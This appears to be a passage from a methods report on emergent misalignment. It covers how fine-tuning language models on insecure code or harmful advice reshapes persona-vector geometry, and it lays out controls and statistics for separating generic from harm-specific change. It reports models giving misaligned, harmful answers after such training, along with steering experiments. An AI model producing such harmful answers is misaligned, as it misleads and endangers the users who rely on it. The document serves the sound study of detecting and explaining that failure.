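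These measurements are of weights, so what they imply for spread depends on the inputs. Suppose an intruder dimension has strength s, reads its input h along a direction v and writes along u. It then adds s(v·h)u to the output. If v·h is the same for all personas, they all shift equally. If it differs between them in a way unrelated to their existing deviations along u, the personas spread out. They move closer together only if the intruder opposes those deviations. By this reasoning, intruder dimensions should widen the spread more often than they shrink it, while full fine-tuning could as easily weaken existing directions as strengthen them. The evidence is mixed. Persona vectors gained effective dimensions in the smaller misaligned models, most of which were trained with LoRA, but LoRA training on harmful answers also halved the angle between sound and harmful advice in Puri and Prakash's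 Llama model.

### Predictions for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Spread | Participation ratio | Unrelated concepts | Evidence in fine-tuned language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shift, raw vectors | No change | No change | No change if they get the same shift | Several studies found large shared shifts |
| Shared shift, normalised vectors | Falls if the shift lengthens the vectors | No change if lengths are equal | Fall by the same factor | Effect on spread untested |
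| Independent shifts | Rises | Rises if the shifts cover many directions | Rise | Not isolated from other causes |
| Answers in one voice | Falls along directions that affect the answer | Rises or falls | Little change | Behavioural tests only |
| Repeated directions | Usually rises | Falls if those directions are already strong | Change only along those directions | Correlation in one LoRA chain |
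| Cross-entropy dynamics | Rises or falls with the targets | Rises or falls | Depend on their own targets | Untested |

Unrelated concepts are particularly useful for distinguishing a shared shift from a single voice. After normalisation, a shared shift reduces every distance at a layer by about the same factor, whether the concept is refusal or the difference between cats and dogs. The reductions in Elcock and colleagues' models are uneven, which suggests a more selective cause, unless the choice of layers explains the unevenness.

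The participation ratio is a poor guide to the mechanism because in most rows it can move in either direction. Its fall in Qwen3-235B could come from answers sharing one style, which would shrink the spread, or from extra variance along a strong direction, which would widen it. Its rise in the smaller models is consistent with independent shifts, but also with noisier averages over generated answers.

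The term Σ mᵢ·eᵢ separates these cases better. It is negative for a pull towards the mean, near zero for independent shifts, and positive when fine-tuning enlarges existing differences. Researchers can compute it from the vectors they already use for the participation ratio, as long as they run both models on the same texts. If the pull comes from changes in the model's answers, a KL penalty should bring the term closer to zero.

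## Controls that separate generic from objective-specific change

A strongly negative Σ mᵢ·eᵢ in a model trained on insecure code would show that its persona vectors had moved towards their mean, but not that insecure code was the reason, because a fine-tune on recipes might have done the same. Researchers therefore need other fine-tunes of the same base model to test whether insecure code lowers the total variance of persona vectors by more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The experiment starts with the base model and one LoRA fine-tune on insecure code, and each model added to these rules out an explanation unrelated to harmful content.

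### Several benign datasets

Secure code would not be enough as the only control, even if fine-tuning on it had not left Qwen3-235B incoherent. A better set of controls has five or more varied benign datasets, such as secure code, recipes, translations, fiction and general chat. Secure code is the closest match in subject and format, and the others show how much benign runs vary.

Controls may vary a great deal in how much they change a model. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, robustness fell by an average of 60 percent after fine-tuning on secure code, but by 26 percent after fine-tuning on good medical advice in each of two Qwen models. The medical runs used a twentieth of the learning rate and four times the batch size, so the datasets alone may not explain the gap. A researcher who used only one of these controls would have reached a very different estimate of generic change depending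 on which one it was.

Subtracting the change from a benign run can also remove most of an apparent effect. Nadaf trained one adapter on harmful data from four domains and another on benign data with the same number of tokens and mix of domains. The harmful data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts by 128.2 on average, and the benign data raised it by 115.2, so 90 percent of the rise was generic. However, 26.9 percent of the answers the model wrote after training on harmful data were misaligned, compared with 1.0 percent after benign data.

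Researchers sometimes train a classifier to tell two fine-tuned models apart by their activations, then credit its success to the concept on which the training data differed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) treats what it calls a LoRA fingerprint control as a required step in such work. The paper also found that the learned distinction lay close to a single direction in two of five architectures and spread over many more directions in two others, so researchers need to repeat the whole experiment on more than one base model.

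### Repeated seeds

Each dataset needs more than one seed, but extra seeds are no substitute for extra datasets. Let σ_D be the standard deviation of the change between benign datasets, and σ_S the standard deviation between seeds on the same dataset. With k datasets and n seeds for each, the variance of the estimated generic change is

σ_D²/k + σ_S²/(kn)

Suppose the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points across datasets (σ_D) and 1.5 across seeds (σ_S). Running five seeds on one dataset gives a standard error of 3.6 points, while running one seed on each of five datasets gives 1.7. Adding four more seeds to each of the five datasets, for a total of 25 runs, lowers the standard error only to 1.6.

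Researchers should measure variation between seeds on the quantity they are studying, because adapters with very different weights can learn nearly the same function. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained LoRA adapters on a multimodal model so that its representations of television episodes would predict viewers' brain scans. Across 15 seeds of one configuration, the weight updates were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.026. This is because the rows of an update BA always lie in the row space of A, which is initialized randomly and changes little in training. But the changes these updates made to the activations had a cosine of 0.86 at the layer used for prediction, so the adapters had learned nearly the same function.

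### Equal training and equal change

A harmful run might compress representations more only because it was longer. To rule this out, all runs should have the same step count, batch size, learning-rate schedule and total answer tokens. Matching the step count is not enough, because longer answers put more tokens into each step.

When Ying and colleagues restricted each adapter to one person's brain data, the prediction score fell by 0.0019. A control with the same extra training but no restriction lost a similar amount, so the loss came from continued training and not from specialising in one person.

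Runs with equal steps can still end at very different distances from the base model. Suppose that after 1,500 steps, a run on insecure code has a KL divergence of 0.4 from the base and has lost 16 percent of its total variance, while a run on a benign dataset has a divergence of 0.2 and has lost 10 percent. Suppose also that the insecure-code run had lost 9 percent when it reached a divergence of 0.2 at step 600. Insecure code then compresses more than the benign dataset at equal steps, but slightly less at equal divergence.

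Comparing models after equal numbers of training steps shows the effect of training on one dataset instead of the other, including the effect of moving the model further. Comparing them at equal divergence from the original model shows whether harmful data rearranges the personas differently from benign data that has changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Both comparisons are correct, but the claim that harmful content damages persona representations distinctively requires the comparison at equal divergence.

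Comparing runs at matched divergence can also hide a real effect. Insecure code may move the model further because a helpful assistant would never write such answers. In that case, the extra distance is part of the harmful content's effect, and matching removes it. Reporting both comparisons is therefore best. This needs no additional training if researchers save checkpoints during every run and plot variance against divergence.

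The divergence should be measured on one fixed set of neutral texts, because divergence on each run's own training data is not comparable between datasets. The persona prompts are also a poor choice, since matching runs by their divergence on those prompts could remove part of the effect under study. Runs can instead be matched by the size of the weight update, but two updates of equal norm can change the activations by very different amounts, depending on which input directions they act on.

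### No-op adapters and random updates

A no-op adapter goes through the whole procedure with a learning rate of zero. B stays at zero, so the model stays identical to the base model, and any change in variance is measurement error. This error may not be zero even on fixed texts. Ying and colleagues found small differences between representations of the same moment when they changed only the length of the later input. They traced most of these differences to low-precision arithmetic in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. If the persona vectors come from answers the model writes, a no-op run with new samples also shows how much sampling alone changes the variance.

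Random updates test whether any weight change of the same size would also compress the representations. One way to make them is to keep the singular values of each trained update and replace its singular vectors with random ones. By the spread identity, such updates should usually widen the spread a little. If they instead shrink it as much as fine-tuning does, the compression probably reflects how the network responds to damage.

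Random updates must match the norm of the trained updates, but that control alone is too lenient. Trained updates act on directions that real inputs use, while random ones mostly miss them and so move the activations less. Nadaf acknowledges a similar limit in his own control, which removed four random directions from a stream of 5,120 dimensions. This takes away less than 0.1 percent of the squared length on average, whereas the four persona directions carry a larger share, and he did not run a control that removed an equal share. The experiment therefore also needs random updates scaled up until they move the activations on neutral texts as far as the trained updates do.

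Random adapters also help calibrate statistics whose chance value isn't obvious. To judge the similarity between misaligned adapters, Nadaf used a null of 0.11, measured from matched random adapters. This is safer than using 0.014, the theoretical value for unrelated directions. As with seeds, several random draws are better than one.

### The same texts, and a working model

Every model reads the same prompts and the same in-character answers, so that differences in generated text don't confound the comparison. The researchers record the vector at the last prompt token and the average vector over the answer, at the same layers in every run. In a related comparison, Nadaf has one model read the same answer after two different descriptions of the speaker. He checks that the answer's token IDs match exactly, which would catch a changed template or a stray space.

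Studies should report the average vector length for every run, along with the total variance before and after rescaling the vectors to a common length, so that readers don't mistake a change of scale for compression.

Coherence matters because a broken model can produce results that look reassuring. Nadaf added the persona direction to the original model's activations at increasing strengths. The share of answers counted as misaligned rose to 45 percent, then fell to about 5 percent at the next strength. It fell because only about 5 percent of the answers were still coherent enough to count, and 87 percent of those were misaligned. In the persona experiment, researchers should choose a minimum coherence score before training and apply it to harmful and benign runs alike. Excluding damaged runs only from the controls would bias the comparison towards any effect that the damage would have hidden.

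### Why broken labels are not neutral

Broken-label training keeps the inputs and targets but destroys the link between them, for instance by pairing each question with the answer to another. The model trains on the same text for the same number of steps, with no real relationship to learn. This control is imperfect because the gradients can still change the model considerably.

Ying and colleagues tested this with their brain-scan data. On correctly paired data, a LoRA adapter raised the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity from 0.291 to 0.326. To break the pairing, they shuffled the order of each viewer's scanning sessions and shifted the recordings by 7 to 55 hours of scanning time. Every target was still a real response from the same person, but to a different scene. After training, they refitted the final linear layer on correctly paired data, so that only damage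 to the model's own representations would remain.

This adapter scored 0.0733 lower than a matched control with the adapter's learning rate set to zero, and did worse in 996 of 1,000 brain regions. Neutral training would have left the two scores about equal. Each configuration was run only once, but the difference is about 95 times the paper's 0.00077 threshold for reliably telling two configurations apart. According to the paper, the damage is expected, because an adapter that minimises squared error against targets unrelated to its input moves the representations towards noise, and refitting the last layer cannot undo that.

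Training on broken labels could either reduce or increase persona spread. When targets are unrelated to inputs, the best prediction for every input is the average target, so training can pull the representations together, as in the toy model of answers in one voice. A model with enough capacity may instead memorise the arbitrary pairs, which requires it to keep similar inputs apart. Suppose insecure code lowers the variance by 16 percent, the broken-label run lowers it by 22 percent, and every ordinary benign dataset lowers it by only 10 percent. Using the broken-label run as the baseline would suggest that insecure code preserves the spread, even though it lowers the variance more than ordinary benign training does.

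Nadaf's first-step measurements are also evidence against treating broken pairs as a neutral control, since they gave the strongest push towards misaligned answers. Broken labels can still show whether a benefit depends on the correct pairing, and in the brain study the benefit disappeared entirely without it. The shuffled-label probes that Liu and colleagues propose avoid the neutrality problem because the shuffled labels are used only to train a classifier on top of a frozen model.

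### Estimating the two parts

Let m be any positive measure, such as total variance or the participation ratio. For each benign run Cⱼ, the log-ratio to the base model B is

yⱼ = log [ m(Cⱼ) / m(B) ]

With k benign runs, the estimated generic change is their mean, and the estimated specific change is the log-ratio of the run of interest F minus that mean:

ĝ = (1/k) Σⱼ yⱼ

ŝ = log [ m(F) / m(B) ] − ĝ

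Logarithms treat shrinkage and growth symmetrically, so a halving (−0.69) and a doubling (+0.69) cancel. They also make results easier to compare across studies. Squaring a distance doubles its log-ratio, which doubles both the estimates and their standard errors, so the evidence is equally strong whether a researcher reports distances or squared distances.

The base model cancels out of ŝ because log m(B) appears in both terms. An error in measuring the base model therefore affects the estimate of generic change but not the estimate of specific change. This helps when the base model differs from all the fine-tunes in some uninteresting way, such as how it handles a chat template.

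To judge whether ŝ is large, compare it with the variation among benign runs. If s is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = ŝ / ( s √(1 + 1/k) )

with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the variation of the run of interest itself and the 1/k for the uncertainty of the mean. The test asks whether F looks like one more benign run. It assumes that the log-ratios are roughly normally distributed and that, if the harmful content made no difference, F would vary as much as the benign runs do.

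### An invented example

Suppose we measure how the total variance of the persona vectors changes in five benign runs and one run on insecure code. In this invented example, the insecure-code run has a log change of −0.18, a loss of 16.5 percent.

| Benign run | Log change | Change in variance | Excess of insecure code over this run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | −0.08 | −7.7% | −0.10 |
| Translations | −0.12 | −11.3% | −0.06 |
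| General chat | −0.05 | −4.9% | −0.13 |
| Fiction | −0.10 | −9.5% | −0.08 |
| Secure code | −0.15 | −13.9% | −0.03 |
| Mean | −0.10 | −9.5% | −0.08 |

The generic change is −0.10, and the benign runs have a standard deviation of 0.038. The insecure-code run fell by 0.08 more than the generic change, so more than half of its total decrease is generic. The standard error of this excess is 0.038 × √1.2, or about 0.042. If insecure code were just another benign dataset, an excess at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in eight (t ≈ −1.9, 4 degrees of freedom, two-sided p ≈ 0.13). The 95 percent interval for the excess runs from −0.20 to +0.04, so the data are compatible with a substantial objective-specific effect and with none.

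The estimated excess would have been −0.13 with general chat as the only control and −0.03 with only secure code. Neither comparison alone would have shown how much the estimate depended on the choice of control.

Dividing the excess by the standard error of the benign mean, 0.038/√5, is a common mistake because it assumes that another insecure-code run would give exactly the same result. It would also make the result look decisive, with a t of about −4.7 and a p-value below 0.01.

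Adding benign runs lowers the p-value only slowly, because the variation of the single harmful run remains. If the excess and the standard deviation stayed the same, it would take 26 benign runs to bring the p-value below 0.05. It is more efficient to use pairs of datasets, with a harmful and a benign version of the same material in each pair, because whatever the two versions share cancels out. Five such pairs with a mean excess of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04 would give a p-value of about 0.01. They would also support a claim about harmful data in general, not just insecure code. But suitable pairs are scarce. Of the four harmful datasets that Costa and Vicente used, the code and medical ones have matched benign versions, and the financial and sports ones do not.

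### Unrelated concepts as a second comparison

Even a clear excess could mean only that insecure code contracts the whole space more than benign data does. To check, researchers can measure concepts that have nothing to do with personas or harm, such as cats and dogs or past and present tense, in the same models and at the same layers. Write ŝ(personas) and ŝ(unrelated) for the excess of the insecure-code run on each. The difference-in-differences is

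δ = ŝ(personas) − ŝ(unrelated)

In the invented example, suppose the squared distances between unrelated concepts have a mean log change of −0.06 in the benign runs and −0.11 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Their excess is −0.05, so δ is −0.08 − (−0.05) = −0.03. Most of the personas' excess then comes from a contraction that affects all concepts, and the remainder, a contraction of about 3 percent in squared distance, is specific to the personas.

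This estimate assumes that, without any effect specific to personas, the gap between the log changes of personas and unrelated concepts would be the same after insecure code as after benign training. The assumption fails if personas and unrelated concepts respond differently to the size of an update. Suppose the log change in persona variance is always twice that of the other distances, and insecure code moves the model one and a half times as far as benign data. If benign training produces log changes of −0.10 for personas and −0.05 for unrelated concepts, insecure code produces −0.15 and −0.075. δ is then −0.025, even though the harmful content has no specific effect on personas. Comparing runs at equal divergence would largely remove this error.

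The estimate is also misleading if harmful training affects the unrelated concepts. If insecure code blurred all distinctions equally and benign data did not, the subtraction would remove a real objective-specific change and leave δ at zero. ŝ and δ should therefore be reported together.

A concept chosen as an unrelated control may still overlap with the concept being studied, so the overlap should be measured. In the model that Nadaf studied, the directions that distinguish reckless from careful speakers overlapped with the directions for writing style at 0.18 and with those for topic at 0.10, on a scale where random directions score about 0.002 and identical ones score 1. Formal and informal writing would therefore be a poor comparison for personas, and even topics are not entirely separate from them.

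A value of δ near zero can also mean the treatment was too weak to affect anything. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from finished misaligned adapters and compared the fall in broad misalignment with the fall in the narrow trained behaviour. The difference-in-differences never indicated a selective repair. But the component made up only 0.3 percent of the weight change, so the edit could hardly have affected either much.

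### Preserving the base geometry during training

These controls can show that a loss of spread belongs to harmful training, but not that it contributes to the harmful behaviour. An intervention can test that. Researchers train on insecure code while holding the arrangement of the personas fixed, and see whether the model still becomes misaligned. The spread identity suggests a suitable loss:

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + γ Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖²

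Here eᵢ is the shift of persona i minus the average shift, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the personas shift identically, the penalty is zero, so it does not prevent the model from drifting towards a villainous character.

Persona-model collapse is not necessary for misalignment if misalignment appears at its usual rate while total variance and participation ratio stay at their base values, even for personas left out of the penalty. A fall in misalignment would be harder to interpret, since the penalty might have interfered with learning. That explanation would be less likely if the model learned to write insecure code as well as it does without the penalty, and if an equally strong penalty on vectors from unrelated texts left misalignment unchanged.

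Costa and Vicente propose a behavioural control that adds a training objective to preserve the base model's questionnaire answers for each persona. They would then test the model on new personas and questions. This would test whether fine-tuning has to weaken the model's ability to play characters. It would provide less evidence about the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which can change even if its answers stay the same.

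Some evidence indicates that a trained behaviour can persist without damage to representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning that stops a model from using some of the rules it learned in pre-training. The model quickly stopped using the rules, but lost the underlying representations only later. A strong enough pull towards the pre-trained weights prevented that loss while the suppression remained. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, sped up the loss. In LoRA training, weight decay shrinks A and B, which pulls the model back towards its pre-trained weights, so a full-parameter run and a LoRA run with equal weight decay are not equivalent controls.

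*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that a penalty on the weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, controls the overall amount of geometric change but not which features change. Penalising the representations directly is more precise, but its benefits have been uneven. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), holding representations close to the model's own starting states reduced forgetting by about half in one run and did not change it in the others.

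The penalty also has to target the same measure that the hypothesis is about. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) tried two penalties while training models further on ten African languages. One lowered the mean cosine similarity between token vectors, and the other made the vectors use the available dimensions more evenly, but neither affected the measure that the other targeted. Similarly, preserving the participation ratio of the personas would not guarantee that the distances between them are preserved.

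### Restoring it afterwards, or imposing it alone

Researchers can also let the geometry change and repair it after training. At a chosen layer, they fit a linear map that takes each persona's deviation from the mean in the fine-tuned model back to its deviation in the base model. They then apply this map whenever the model runs. With 1,000 personas and 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted map could fit these personas perfectly and still fail on others, so the map should act on a limited number of directions and also work on personas that weren't used to fit it. If the model is still misaligned after the repair, the altered geometry at that layer does not sustain the misalignment.

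Removing directions during training can have a different effect from removing them afterwards. In Nadaf's model, removing the persona directions throughout training eliminated all of the misalignment, but removing them only after training eliminated about 36 percent. Removing random directions after training brought no reduction. The persona directions may matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it, or removing them after training may be a weaker intervention. Editing the weights after training had even less effect. When Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, about 97 percent of the persona structure remained along those same directions.

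The results should include role-playing ability as well as misalignment. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented training from writing into weight directions that misaligned adapters share. The preference for misaligned answers fell somewhat more than under a random constraint, though the evidence for the fall was borderline. When the model was asked to portray a harmful author, its preference for an in-character answer dropped from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. Such an intervention could reduce misalignment by damaging the model's ability to play characters, which the persona experiment is meant to preserve.

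The reverse experiment changes the geometry without any harmful data. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses this design to study a different question. It trains LoRA adapters only on a loss that makes certain difference vectors parallel, and separately tests whether the model's inferences change. A version for personas would use a loss that reduces total variance or participation ratio by the amount seen after fine-tuning on insecure code. If that alone made the model misaligned, and random updates of the same size did not, compression would be a cause of the misalignment. If the model only became worse at telling characters apart, compression would explain the inconsistent role-play but not the harmful answers.
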